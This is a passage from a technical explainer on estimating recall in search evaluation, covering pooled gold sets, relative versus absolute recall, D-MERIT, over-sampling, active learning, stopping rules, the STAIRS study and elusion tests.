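The newer, stronger systems tended to retrieve more relevant passages that had not been labelled, but their scores did not always rise the most once those passages were labelled. The share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top ten rose by 23 points for BM25, an old keyword method, and by 11 points for Arctic, a recent neural system. Arctic already had a labelled passage in its top ten for most queries, so its score had less room to rise.

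The penalty can also be small. *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark for finding laboratory protocols, compares scores with and without the relevant paragraphs that its makers recovered from a set of near misses. The average score changed only slightly, and the order of the systems stayed largely the same. This is limited support for relative recall because the scores were nDCG@10, which measures how close to the top of its first ten results a system places relevant items and depends much less than recall on the number of relevant items.

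Systems outside the pool also lose precision. In *QO-Bench*, a system that extracts events into a database came second on recall but fourth on a measure combining recall and precision. It ranked lower partly because it returned real events from outside the pool, which the scoring counted as errors.

### When the gold set grows

If the evaluator adds C to the pool, its 280 unknown relevant items enter the gold set, which grows from 400 to 680. Coverage rises to 68%, and every score changes:

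| System | Absolute recall | Relative recall, pool of A and B | Relative recall, pool of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 75% | 44% |
| B | 24% | 60% | 35% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 59% |

A returns the same items as before, but its score drops by 31 points. The new scores are closer to the truth and rank the systems correctly, but all three are still about one and a half times too high.

The same thing happened on a small scale when NIST's judges enlarged the TREC-8 gold set. Voorhees and colleagues report that mean average precision fell from 0.469 to 0.459 for the best run and from 0.260 to 0.257 for the median one. Even the best of the new neural runs, whose results had helped to find the extra documents, fell from 0.2728 to 0.2721. Each run had found only a few of the new documents, so its score gained less from them than it lost from the larger denominator.

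Ban and colleagues measured how the gold set grew as they added their 25 systems one at a time, in random order. The number of new relevant passages per system fell almost to zero, so they conclude that the enlarged test sets will be fair to future systems. But this shows only that, among these 25 systems, the top tens of those added later contained almost no relevant passages that the earlier ones had missed. A system that searches differently, as C does, could still find many more.

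### A gold set drawn at random

If every relevant item has the same chance of being in the gold set, which is not the case in a pool, then on average the share of the relevant items a system finds that are in the gold set equals the coverage. The last two terms of the identity then cancel, so relative recall is an unbiased estimate of absolute recall, and the evaluator can compute it without knowing R.

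*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives the estimator in its usual form. The evaluator labels a random sample of the collection, counts the relevant items in it, and calculates what share of them the system found. In the invented collection, a random sample of 5,000 items would contain about 50 relevant ones, of which A would have found about 15, or 30%. This estimate would typically be off by about 6.5 points, but it would be right on average, even though the 50 items are only 5% of the relevant set. The pool contains 400 relevant items, or 40% of the set, but its estimate of A's recall is 45 points too high.

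The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of relevant items in the sample. The sample must come from the whole collection, because 50 items drawn at random from the pool's gold set would estimate A's relative recall, which is 75%, rather than its absolute recall.

Lewis and colleagues show that using the sample to decide when to stop searching introduces a new bias. They study technology-assisted review, in which a program repeatedly selects the next documents for lawyers or medical reviewers to read. A common rule is to stop as soon as the reviewers have found the target share of the sampled relevant documents. This means checking the recall estimate repeatedly and stopping the first time it is high enough, which is often when it is high by luck.

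They prove this with a deliberately simple collection in which all N documents are relevant, the target is 50% and the sample has n documents. The expected recall when the review stops is

(1/2) × n / (n + 1) × (N + 1) / N

For a large collection, this is 45.5% with a sample of 10 and 49.5% with a sample of 100. The corrected rule requires reviewers to find at most one more of the sampled relevant documents before they stop.

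### D-MERIT: a test against a nearly complete gold set

An evaluator needs a nearly complete gold set to measure how much an incomplete one matters in practice. Rassin and colleagues built D-MERIT for this purpose from 6,477,139 passages taken from the introductions of Wikipedia articles. Each query is a request for the members of a group, such as the camouflage artists of the First World War, and a passage is relevant if it is evidence that someone or something belongs to the group.

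They used Wikipedia's structure, rather than search, to find relevant passages. They took the groups from tables in articles whose titles begin with "List of", keeping the columns in which every member has its own article. For each member, they used Wikipedia's record of incoming links to collect the articles that mention it, and they dropped any group with a member that had more than 10,000 such links. GPT-4 then judged the candidate passages and worded the queries. After they discarded queries with fewer than five relevant passages, 1,196 queries remained, with 60,333 relevant passages. The median query has 22 relevant passages, and the most for any query is 682.

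To check for gaps, the D-MERIT study built an ordinary pool for 23 of the queries from the top 20 passages of 12 search systems. Of the pool's 2,329 passages, 346 were relevant. D-MERIT already had 311 of these, and human raters found the other 35. D-MERIT had 990 relevant passages for the same queries, so the two methods together found 1,025, of which the pool had 34% and D-MERIT 97%. If these 1,025 were the whole relevant set, each search system's relative recall at 20, with counts summed over the 23 queries, would be about three times its absolute recall.

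By extending the trend, Rassin and colleagues estimate that pooling to depth 100 would have found 638 relevant passages, 60 of them new to D-MERIT, which would put the pool's coverage at 61% and D-MERIT's at 94.5%. The top ten passages of 12 systems covered 31.7% of D-MERIT's relevant passages, averaged over queries, and they project that 100 systems would cover 47.1%. This projection is only a rough guide because it extends a curve fitted to between one and 12 systems.

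D-MERIT's coverage is probably lower than 97%. A human rater checked a sample of GPT-4's labels and rejected 141 of 650 "relevant" labels and 57 of 650 "not relevant" ones. If those rates applied to all 3,206 candidates for the 23 queries, about 775 of the 990 passages GPT-4 labeled relevant would actually be relevant, and GPT-4 would have wrongly rejected about 190 others. Coverage would then be about 80%. The rater saw GPT-4's label before deciding, which probably made disagreement less likely. Even so, D-MERIT is far more complete than the pool.

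Absolute recall against this gold set was low. The best of the 12 systems, SPLADE++, found 24% of the relevant passages in its top 20 and 45% in its top 100, averaged over queries. BM25 found 17% and 36%.

Rassin and colleagues then asked whether a much smaller gold set would put the systems in the same order. They kept one relevant passage per query, ranked the systems by recall at 20, and compared the result with the ranking from the full set:

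| How the single gold passage was chosen | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.936 | 3.2% |
| From the article with the most incoming links | 0.696 | 15.1% |
| The shortest | 0.696 | 15.1% |
| The longest | 0.545 | 22.8% |
| The first that one of the systems retrieved | 0.616 | 19.2% |

The random choice is the exception described above, and its errors mostly cancel out over 1,196 queries. Agreement is somewhat weaker at other cut-offs, with a tau of 0.815 for recall at 5 and 0.894 for recall at 100.

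The last row of the table is closest to how datasets such as MS MARCO get their labels. Rassin and colleagues used each of the 12 systems in turn to select the passages and averaged the results, leaving the selecting system out of its own ranking. This favored systems similar to the selecting one. For example, QLD, a keyword method like BM25, ranked first when BM25 selected the passages and last when any of several neural systems did.

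They also grouped the pairs of systems by how clearly the full gold set separated them, as measured by the p-value of a significance test. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Difference between the two systems | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.01 | 0.658 | 17.1% |
| p from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.333 | 33.3% |
| p of 0.05 or more | 0.0 | 50% |

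For systems of similar quality, a single system-chosen passage per query orders them no better than chance. Rassin and colleagues conclude that one label is probably enough when one system is far better than another. The table only modestly supports this, since one in six of the clearest pairs was still in the wrong order. However, with nearly 1,200 queries, even a moderate difference can produce a p-value below 0.01, so the first row probably mixes large gaps with moderate ones.

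Labeling more of the relevant passages reduces ordering errors. With about 20% of them in the gold set, the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell to about 10% for the clearest differences. For the least clear differences, nearly all the relevant passages were needed. A pool that covers a third of the relevant set can therefore be enough to detect a large improvement but not enough to choose between two good systems.

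The reliance on Wikipedia limits these findings. The method requires existing lists with linked items, so nobody can use it to check the coverage of a web or legal collection. It misses members that a list omits and passages that mention a member without linking to its article. All the queries ask for members of a group, and Rassin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test questions with a single answer, which make up much of MS MARCO. Relevance is also unusually clear-cut here, with two expert annotators agreeing on 94% of 400 cases. The exact shares of wrongly ordered pairs may therefore differ in other collections, but random selection should keep its advantage because that follows from the mathematics.

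### Claims that relative recall cannot support

Relative recall measures the share of the pool's relevant items that a system finds, so it can be much higher than absolute recall. The invented pool covers 40% of all relevant items, so a contributor with a relative recall of 95% would have found 38% of them. Merging the results of A and B would produce a system with a relative recall of 100% and an absolute recall of 40%.

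Sampson and colleagues' test of a search filter shows how much recall depends on the denominator. The filter picks out randomized trials in MEDLINE, a database of medical literature. Their gold set was the 2,014 trials that 105 systematic reviews had included. MEDLINE contained 1,456 of these, and the broadest version of the filter found 1,422, a relative recall of 98%. Measured against all 2,014 trials, its recall was about 70%. The 98% figure describes the filter fairly, because the filter cannot find trials that MEDLINE lacks, but a reviewer who searched only MEDLINE would miss almost a third of the trials.

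Even the 98% may be too high. The study included only reviews that had used the filter in their own searches, so the filter was in effect a contributing system. The reviewers typically searched five databases and also used other methods, such as checking reference lists, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

The denominator also shrinks when a search has several stages and the evaluator measures only one. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of the marketing of software for legal document review, describes a search with three stages whose recall is 70%, 80% and 75%. Together they find 70% × 80% × 75% = 42% of the relevant documents. A vendor who measures only the middle stage reports 80%, because the denominator omits documents that an earlier keyword search excluded. Lewis and colleagues note that parties in lawsuits have faced sanctions for missing their stated recall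 targets.

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable either. A's score fell from 75% to 44% on the same query and collection only because the pool changed. Two benchmarks usually differ in their queries, documents and judges as well, so a system that scores 80% on one and 60% on another may have found the same share of the relevant items in both. Voorhees states that comparing scores directly between two TREC collections is invalid, and that even a subset of a collection counts as a different collection. Comparing searches over different material requires a method designed for it, such as the one Clarke and Willett (1997) devised in *Estimating the recall performance of Web search engines* to compare AltaVista, Excite and Lycos, which had each indexed a different set of web pages.

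A score near 100% means that the system has found nearly everything the contributors found, not that the search problem is solved. The benchmark can no longer measure improvements beyond that. The gold set also reflects the opinions of particular judges. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had two new people label each topic of TREC's 2019 deep learning collection. The new judges often disagreed with the original ones about individual passages, but the ranking of systems changed little (tau = 0.897).

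Parry and colleagues then scored the new judges against the original labels, as if the judges were search systems. This gave a realistic upper limit of about 0.81 out of 1 for nDCG@10, and the best systems had already reached 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher might only have learned the original judges' preferences. nDCG@10 measures the ordering of the top ten results, not recall, but disagreement between judges affects recall too. To reach 100% recall, a system must return every item that one judge accepted, including those that another judge would reject.

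## Over-sampling: judging more candidates than the systems return

In over-sampling, evaluators judge items well beyond the cut-off at which they score the systems, and use all the relevant items they find as the total for recall. The larger gold set brings relative recall closer to absolute recall. A system still gets credit only for relevant items above its cut-off, so the extra judgments change only the denominator.

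In the invented collection, suppose the evaluator reads another 2,200 promising items after the first 800 and finds 220 more relevant ones.

| | Pool of A and B | After over-sampling | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items judged | 800 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Known relevant items | 400 | 620 | 1,000 |
| Recall of A | 75% | 48% | 30% |
| Recall of B | 60% | 39% | 24% |

A's score of 48% is still 1.6 times its true recall. The evaluator has already judged everything A and B returned, so further reading can only lower their scores. If the labels are right, 48% is therefore an upper limit on A's recall. Relevant items also get harder to find as the evaluator reads on. Each one took an average of two judgments in the first 800 items and ten in the next 2,200. The 97,000 unread items contain 380 relevant ones, or about one in 255.

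### Deeper lists, more retrievers and new queries

The simplest way to over-sample, which needs no new software, is to judge to a deeper cut-off. An evaluator who wants recall at 20 judges each system's top 100 and divides by all the relevant items found there. However, a system's hundredth result is often similar to its tenth. The AQUAINT runs still returned documents full of title words at rank 55. Adding a different kind of retriever, such as an embedding model alongside a keyword method, brings in other sorts of items. So does rewording the query, such as searching for both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" and merging the results.

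A judge can also search, label the results, use them to write a better query, and repeat until new queries return no more relevant items. *Efficient Construction of Large Test Collections* (Cormack, Palmer and Clarke, 1998) called this interactive searching and judging. A small team can build a collection this way without dozens of contributing groups, but the gold set then depends on the team's queries. D-MERIT avoided this dependence by following Wikipedia links, but most collections have no such links.

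Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, measured what extra depth and extra retrievers add. Mamaretrieval is a benchmark of 3,185 clinical questions for midwives, with 63,650 short passages from guidelines and textbooks. Ren's first pool took the top ten passages from each of three retrievers, about 25 per question. For a sample of 100 questions, Ren then judged the top 20 from those three retrievers and two more. The first pool contained about 49% of the relevant passages found in either round, and the wider pool contained about 99%. For the released benchmark, Ren pooled the top 20 of six retrievers, which gave 230,964 labels.

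The 49% is good evidence that the first pool missed about half of the known relevant chunks, even though they were easy to find. The 99% is much weaker evidence because it is measured against the relevant chunks in the two pools together, and the wider pool already includes the top ten of the original three retrievers. It could hardly have scored much below 100%. The same audit of the invented collection would put the first 800 items at 65% (400 / 620) and the full 3,000 at 100%, although the 3,000 contain only 62% of the relevant set.

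Ren describes the released pool as "near-saturated at the top of the ranking". Counting the relevant chunks that only the sixth retriever found would test this better. Ren is more cautious when advising users, naming recall at k as the measure most vulnerable to missing labels and recommending that they lead with measures that need only one relevant chunk, such as whether the top k contains any.

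### Taking the total from the top 2K

Schwartz and colleagues tested a very cheap form of over-sampling. To score a system's top K items, they count the relevant items in its top 2K and use that number as the total. They put it into the F measure, which combines precision and recall:

F = n / (αK + (1 − α)R)

Here n is the number of relevant items in the top K, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of precision. The formula gives precision at α = 1 and recall at α = 0. The estimated version, Fe, replaces R with the number of relevant items in the top 2K.

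The count is a poor basis for comparing systems on recall alone. Suppose that R is 8 and that a system has three relevant items in its top five and four in its top ten. Its recall at 5 is 38%, but the estimate is 3 / 4, or 75%. A second system has two relevant items in its top five and none in the next five, so its recall is 25% but its estimate is 100%. The second system gets the higher estimate because the denominator is the number of relevant items in each system's own top ten, and it has none in ranks six to ten. Including precision reduces the problem. With α at one half, Fe is 0.67 for the first system and 0.57 for the second, which ranks them correctly.

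Schwartz and colleagues studied systems that pass the top K passages to a language model, which then writes an answer. They tested four small embedding models on queries from arXiv abstracts, MS MARCO, Natural Questions and two versions of HotpotQA. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and scored them from 1 to 5 against an ideal answer based on all the relevant passages. They then checked how closely each measure followed these scores. When K was large compared with R, Fe sometimes followed them better than F calculated with the true total.

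They suspect that the relevant passages in the top 2K matter more for the answer because they are closest to the query in the embedding, so a language model can probably use them more easily. A relevant passage much further down counts towards R but might improve the answer very little. This makes Fe a reasonable predictor of answer quality, but it does not make the top 2K a good estimate of the total. A lawyer who must hand over every relevant file, for example, needs a recall figure that also counts the relevant files ranked far down.

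The queries also had only 2 to 15 relevant items each, so a top 2K of moderate size could cover most of them. In the invented collection, with 1,000 relevant items, a system with 15 relevant items in its top 20 has a recall of 1.5%. Its top 40 can contain at most 35 relevant items, so its estimated recall is at least 15/35, or about 43%.

Their other measure, T, needs no total:

T = (1 − α)n − α(K − n) / K

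The first term rewards relevant items and the second penalizes the share of irrelevant ones. With α at one half, three relevant items in the top five give 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and two give 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. T tracked answer quality better than F on arXiv and on the sentence version of HotpotQA, worse on MS MARCO, and about equally well on the other two datasets. T can compare systems on the same queries without an estimate of R. But it does not measure completeness, because three relevant items in the top five score 1.3 whether the collection holds three relevant items or 3,000.

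### Letting the judgments choose the next item

A fixed depth spends as many judgments on a poor run as on a good one. Cormack and colleagues therefore also proposed move-to-front pooling, which reads further down the runs that are producing relevant items. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. The judge takes the run with the highest priority and reads its first unjudged document.
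2. If the document is relevant, the judge reads the next unjudged one in the same run.
3. At the first irrelevant document, the judge moves to the run that now has the highest priority.

TREC did not adopt the method at the time because its organizers feared bias, according to *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022).

Losada, Parapar and Barreiro (2018), in *Cost-effective construction of Information Retrieval test collections*, describe a more formal version based on the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must balance playing the best one so far against trying the others. Here each run is a machine, judging its next unread document is a play, and a relevant document is the prize.

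Thompson sampling is one way to strike the balance. In *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026), each ranked list has a probability distribution for the chance that its next unseen document is relevant. At each step the program draws a random value from every distribution and chooses the list with the highest one. A list with only two judgments has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes high enough for the program to choose it again, which almost never happens for a list with forty misses and no hits. The program can also choose to create a new list.

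In simulations on collections that people had already judged, Losada and colleagues found that a simple bandit needed fewer judgments than any competing method and ranked systems much as the full pool did. NIST then used a bandit to build a new collection, the 2017 Common Core, with about 1.8 million news articles, 50 topics and 30,030 judgments. *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques* (Voorhees, 2018) explains two practical problems that did not arise in the simulations. Judges need time to learn a topic, and somebody must divide the budget among topics before anyone knows how many relevant documents each has.

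The collection was worse than NIST had expected. A large share of the known relevant documents were unique to one team or another, meaning that no other team had retrieved them, and for 21 topics more than a third of the judged documents were relevant. Further experiments showed that the selection method could be unfair even to contributors. NIST's bandit was greedy, meaning that it favoured whichever run looked most productive. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, compares it with a sampling method that gives documents at different ranks different chances of selection. Each method chose an average of 300 documents per topic, fewer than the number of relevant documents for some topics. The table compares the resulting rankings of runs with the rankings from the full judgments:

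| Selection method | Tau, MAP | Largest drop, MAP | Tau, precision at 10 | Largest drop, precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy bandit | 0.980 | 2 places | 0.937 | 11 places |
| Sampling by rank | 0.961 | 7 places | 0.999 | 1 place |

The bandit did better on MAP, so greedy selection is not worse in every respect. But ordinary pooling gets precision at 10 exactly right for the runs that contribute to the pool, and here one run fell 11 places, probably because the judges never read all of its top ten.

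Topic 389 shows how this happens. It had 324 known relevant documents, and one run had 98 of them in its top 100. The bandit kept choosing documents from that run, which supplied a third of the relevant documents in the judged set, while relevant documents from other runs went unjudged. This also distorts recall, because the gold set contains nearly all the relevant documents the favoured run found but only some of those the other runs found. Even contributing runs therefore no longer share one coverage factor. Voorhees concludes that the aim should be an unbiased set of relevant documents, not the largest possible one.

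### Continuous active learning

Continuous active learning does not depend on the runs. It uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to predict whether an item is relevant. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, set out the steps:

1. The reviewer supplies at least one relevant example, which can be a description of the topic, and one irrelevant example.
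2. The program trains the classifier on all the labels so far.
3. It ranks every unjudged item by predicted relevance and gives the top batch to the reviewer.
4. The reviewer labels the batch, and the process returns to step 2 until a stopping rule applies.

Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman developed the best-known version, AutoTAR, in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015). They wanted a method that did not depend on the searcher's skill or honesty, since a party to a lawsuit may have little incentive to search well. AutoTAR adds random unjudged items to the training data as presumed irrelevant examples and makes each batch 10% larger than the last.

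The classifier that extended the Deep Learning track's shallow pools worked this way. In 2020 it picked 100 documents at a time for each topic until NIST's judges had read more than twice the estimated number of relevant documents plus 100, or until nearly everything they read seemed to be relevant. The leave-out-uniques test does not work for such a collection because no relevant document belongs to one run alone. Voorhees instead left whole teams out of the process and found that the classifier recovered their documents. In 5,760 comparisons, tau fell below 0.92 only once. The process failed in 2021, when there were too many relevant documents to find.

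TREC's Total Recall track, in 2015 and 2016, tested whether a search could find nearly every relevant document. Participants submitted documents one at a time to a server, which immediately replied whether each was relevant. In 2016 they also had to declare when they would stop. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2016) reports results for 34 topics and 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. An automatic baseline that used active learning had found about 95% of the known relevant emails when it declared a stop. Two commercial teams whose staff helped search had found about 74%. No run consistently beat the baseline in either year.

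The 95% is relative recall, and its denominator came from over-sampling. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) explain in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* that the organizers used interactive searching and two machine-learning methods to choose documents for judging. NIST's assessors labelled 61,985 documents, about 1,800 per topic or 0.6% of the emails, and found 36,021 (58%) relevant. Such a high share would be a warning in an ordinary pool, but it is less conclusive here because the methods were looking for relevant documents. Voorhees reports that for some topics in TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers on the pandemic, almost three quarters of the judged documents were relevant, and the collection still passed its stability tests.

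A gold set built with machine learning might favour systems that use machine learning, so Grossman and colleagues made several checks. On 800,000 tweets that paid members of the public had labelled independently, the baseline reached 93%. They also sampled 50 emails per topic from the whole collection and had three other assessors label each one. The baseline's recall was 88% by majority vote, but 70% to 73% by any single assessor's labels. Grossman and colleagues attribute much of this drop to wrong labels. If 30% of the documents that an assessor accepts are irrelevant, even a perfect search would appear to have a recall of 70%.

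One commercial team complained that assessors had judged only 59% of its top results, compared with 88% for the baseline. One of the researchers read a sample without knowing which emails had already been judged. About 79% of the judged emails were relevant, but only 10% of the unjudged ones were. So about 4% of the team's top results were relevant emails that it got no credit for, too few to change the order of the systems.

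These checks support the ranking better than they support the 95% figure. For topic 434, the gold set had 38 relevant emails, and the baseline found 37 of them in its first 83 documents. Grossman and colleagues acknowledge that the sample could have missed another 38 if they were unlike the known ones, which would make recall 49% rather than 97%. They argue that if this were common, some such emails would have been found over 34 topics. That is a good argument against a systematic failure, but not against a failure on a particular topic.

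They also checked whether the systems missed whole themes. Assessors sorted the relevant emails into 348 folders by subject, and the baseline's average recall per folder was again about 95%. But the assessors made the folders from emails they already had, so a theme nobody had found could not have a folder.

### When the curve flattens

Reviewers often plot the number of relevant items found against the number read. The curve rises steeply and then flattens. A flat curve shows that the next item is unlikely to be relevant, but many relevant items may still be missing if many items remain unread. In the invented collection, the curve would look flat to someone reading the remaining 97,000 items in random order, because only one in 255 is relevant, yet those items include 38% of the relevant set.

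A common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant items in a row, such as 50 or 200. If the evaluator of the invented collection stopped at 3,000 items and then read unjudged ones at random, there would be an 82% chance that the next 50 were all irrelevant and a 46% chance that the next 200 were. Bron and colleagues report that this rule often gives low recall or saves little work, and frequently misses the usual target of 95% recall.

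The knee rule, also from Cormack and Grossman, uses the shape of the whole curve. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, give the details. The program draws a straight line from the start of the curve to the current point and finds the knee, the point on the curve farthest from that line. It then divides the slope before the knee by the slope after it:

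ratio = (relevant up to the knee / items up to the knee) ÷ ((relevant since the knee + 1) / items since the knee)

The review stops when it has covered at least 1,000 items and the ratio has reached 156 minus the number of relevant items found, with that number capped at 150. The required ratio is therefore 136 when 20 relevant items have been found, and 6 when 150 or more have been found.

Suppose the evaluator's curve has a knee at 800 items. The slope is 400 / 800, or 0.5, before the knee and 221 / 2,200, or 0.1, after it. The ratio is about 5, so the evaluator continues. If the remaining items came up in random order, the ratio would reach 6 after roughly 470 more, and the review would stop with 62% of the relevant set found. This is fairly close to the rule's intended recall of 70%, but far below near-complete recall.

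Yang and colleagues simulated 450 reviews of news articles and measured how far above or below a recall target each stopping rule ended up. For a target of 90%, the knee rule had a root-mean-square error of 17 points. A cruder rule, which stopped at the first batch of 200 documents with 20 or fewer relevant ones, had an error of 63 points. Yang and colleagues also proposed estimating how many relevant documents remain by adding up the classifier's predicted probabilities for all the unread documents. This did better than the other rules on average, but at high targets it undercounted the last relevant documents and so overestimated recall.

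All of these rules rely on items that the search process selected or on the classifier's predictions. Suppose most of the relevant emails about a bridge use the bridge's name, but the engineers refer to it by a job number. The classifier learns the name and gives the engineers' emails low scores, so no reviewer reads them and the classifier never gets an example with the job number to learn from. The curve flattens at the same point whether there are no such emails or 380 of them. Reviewers can tell these cases apart only by reading items that the process would not have chosen, which is why stopping rules with statistical guarantees use random samples.

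## Random samples of the items nobody retrieved

The best-known study to sample unread items also revealed how far users can misjudge their own searches.

### The STAIRS study

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for words and combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, roughly 350,000 pages, which a company was using to defend itself in a large lawsuit. According to Blair's *STAIRS Redux* (1996), the suit was over the construction of San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system, with $237 million at stake.

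The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case and the software turned these into queries. The lawyers graded the results and asked for more searching where they wanted it. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents the searches had missed. Most requests had 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection, so a random sample of manageable size would often contain none. As a check, they also sampled the whole collection at random and found no missed relevant documents.

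The researchers therefore sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents. If a lawyer had accepted the results of a query for four terms, they took the documents that matched three of the terms but not the fourth, then those that matched only two, and so on. They also added synonyms. They sent random samples from these sets to the lawyers, who did not know that the documents came from outside their own search results.

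Blair and Maron measured 40 requests and found an average precision of 79% and an average recall of 20%. (They write "less than 20 percent" in their summary, but the mean in their table is 20.0%.) Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one request reached the lawyers' 75% target. The lawyers could not have noticed the low recall from the results, because they saw only the documents the searches returned, and about four fifths of those were relevant.

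Apart from sampling error, the recall figures are upper limits, because any relevant documents outside the sampled sets would lower them. When the researchers sent the lawyers the same documents again weeks later, the lawyers did not change any from relevant to irrelevant or back. The study is therefore strong evidence that the lawyers were badly wrong, but weaker evidence of exactly how much they had missed. Blair estimates that repeating it in 1996 would have cost more than $500,000.

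### Estimating recall from the remainder

An evaluator who can afford a larger sample can draw it from everything the search left behind, with no guess about where the missed items are. For a single search,

estimated recall = relevant found / (relevant found + sampled prevalence × size of the remainder)

Prevalence is the share of a group of items that is relevant. In the invented collection, the remainder is the 99,200 items that neither A nor B returned, 600 of which are relevant. A random sample of 2,000 should contain about 12 of these. If it contains exactly 12, the sampled prevalence is 0.6%, which gives an estimate of 595 missed relevant items. Adding the 400 known relevant items gives an estimated R of 995, so A's estimated recall is 300 / 995, or 30%, and B's is 24%.

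Both estimates are almost exactly right, but the evaluator cannot know that, because another sample might easily have contained 7 relevant items or 18. The 95% interval for the number of missed items runs from roughly 310 to 1,040, which puts A's recall between 21% and 42%. Before sampling, the evaluator knew only that it lay between 0.3% and 75%. Narrowing the range took 2,000 judgments, two and a half times as many as the pool required.

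Much greater precision is expensive. With p as the prevalence, the number of judgments needed to estimate the missed items to within 10%, at 95% confidence, is about

(1.96 / 0.1)² × (1 − p) / p

Here that comes to about 63,000. The sample would be a large part of the remainder, which makes it more informative, and correcting for this lowers the number to about 39,000. The same calculation for other collections separates the effect of size from that of prevalence:

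| Items in the remainder | Relevant items among them | Prevalence | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,200 | 600 | 0.6% | 39,000 |
| 9,920,000 | 60,000 | 0.6% | 63,000 |
| 99,200 | 6,000 | 6% | 5,600 |
| 992,000 | 600 | 0.06% | 390,000 |

A remainder a hundred times larger needs only 1.6 times as many judgments if prevalence stays the same, while a tenfold drop in prevalence requires ten times as many. Size matters mainly when a collection grows but the number of relevant items does not, as in the last row, because prevalence then falls. Yang and colleagues give a similar rule for recall itself. Estimating it to within five percentage points takes a sample with about 385 relevant documents, or about 38,500 judgments at a prevalence of 1%.

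### The elusion test

Lawyers who review documents with software often use the same kind of random sample for a simpler check, the elusion test. It estimates elusion, the proportion of relevant documents among those the review set aside, and the review passes if the estimate is low enough.

A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" on this number in legal review, where one stopping rule is to read 2,399 documents plus 1.2 more for every relevant one found.

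A margin of two percentage points is wide when relevant items are rare. In the invented example, 2% of the remainder is 1,984 items. A reviewer who read only the 800 pooled items could truthfully report an elusion below 2% even if the review had found just 17% of the relevant items. The pool missed 60% of the relevant items even though the actual elusion is only 0.6%.

Elusion is the fraction of unretrieved items that are relevant, while recall is the fraction of relevant items that were retrieved. In an example from *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, so the audit guarantees only 50% recall.

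A stricter version of the test requires the sample to contain no relevant documents. If a sample of n items contains none, the prevalence is below about 3 / n at 95% confidence. If a sample of 2,000 from the remainder in the invented example contained none, at most about 150 relevant items would have been missed, and the pool would hold at least 73% of the relevant set.

To guarantee that the pool held 95% of it, the evaluator would have to rule out 22 or more missed items. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula, that takes a sample of about 12,600 without a single relevant item. They also prove a minimum for any valid method, even one that chooses each item in the light of the labels so far. If the method wrongly passes a bad search at most 5% of the time, and passes a perfect one at least 95% of the time, it must read on average at least

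0.9 × size of the remainder / number of missed items to rule out

which is about 4,100 items here. The argument is simple. Take a remainder with no relevant items, which the method usually passes, and make 22 random items relevant. Unless the method happens to read one of them, it gets exactly the same labels as before and passes the search again.

Labels from the retrieved items cannot replace a random sample of the unretrieved ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from the retrieved items alone put no useful limit on what the search missed. The guarantees also assume that the audit labels contain no errors, and when relevant items are this rare, a few false positives can badly inflate the estimate of how many were missed.

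### Why the usual interval fails

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) shows that recall estimates from small samples are too high on average. In one example, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it does not return, so the true recall is 25%. With samples of 100 documents from each group, the average estimate is 31%. The average is too high because samples with unusually few missed relevant documents raise the estimate more than samples with unusually many lower it.

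Webber points out that this gives people who test their own systems a reason to sample less. If the evaluator of the invented collection read only 100 items from the remainder, there would be a 55% chance of finding nothing relevant. The estimate of A's recall would then be 75%, the same as the estimate from the pool alone.

A confidence interval around the estimate should make such weak evidence apparent. The usual method, the normal approximation, extends the interval 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. With 12 relevant items in a sample of 2,000, it works tolerably, giving 20% to 40% for A's recall where the exact method gives 21% to 42%. But with one relevant item in a sample of 200, it gives −3% to 70%, while the exact method gives 10% to 73%.

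The normal method gives unreliable intervals for two reasons. Its intervals are symmetric, but recall must lie between 0% and 100% and its estimates are skewed. The method also calculates the standard error from the sample's own prevalence, so if the sample of unretrieved items contains no relevant ones, the calculated error for that part is zero. If the evaluator has also read everything the search retrieved, the estimated recall is then 100% ± 0. In TREC's 2009 legal track, the method gave one team an interval from 49% to 107%, although the organizers knew the team had missed several relevant documents.

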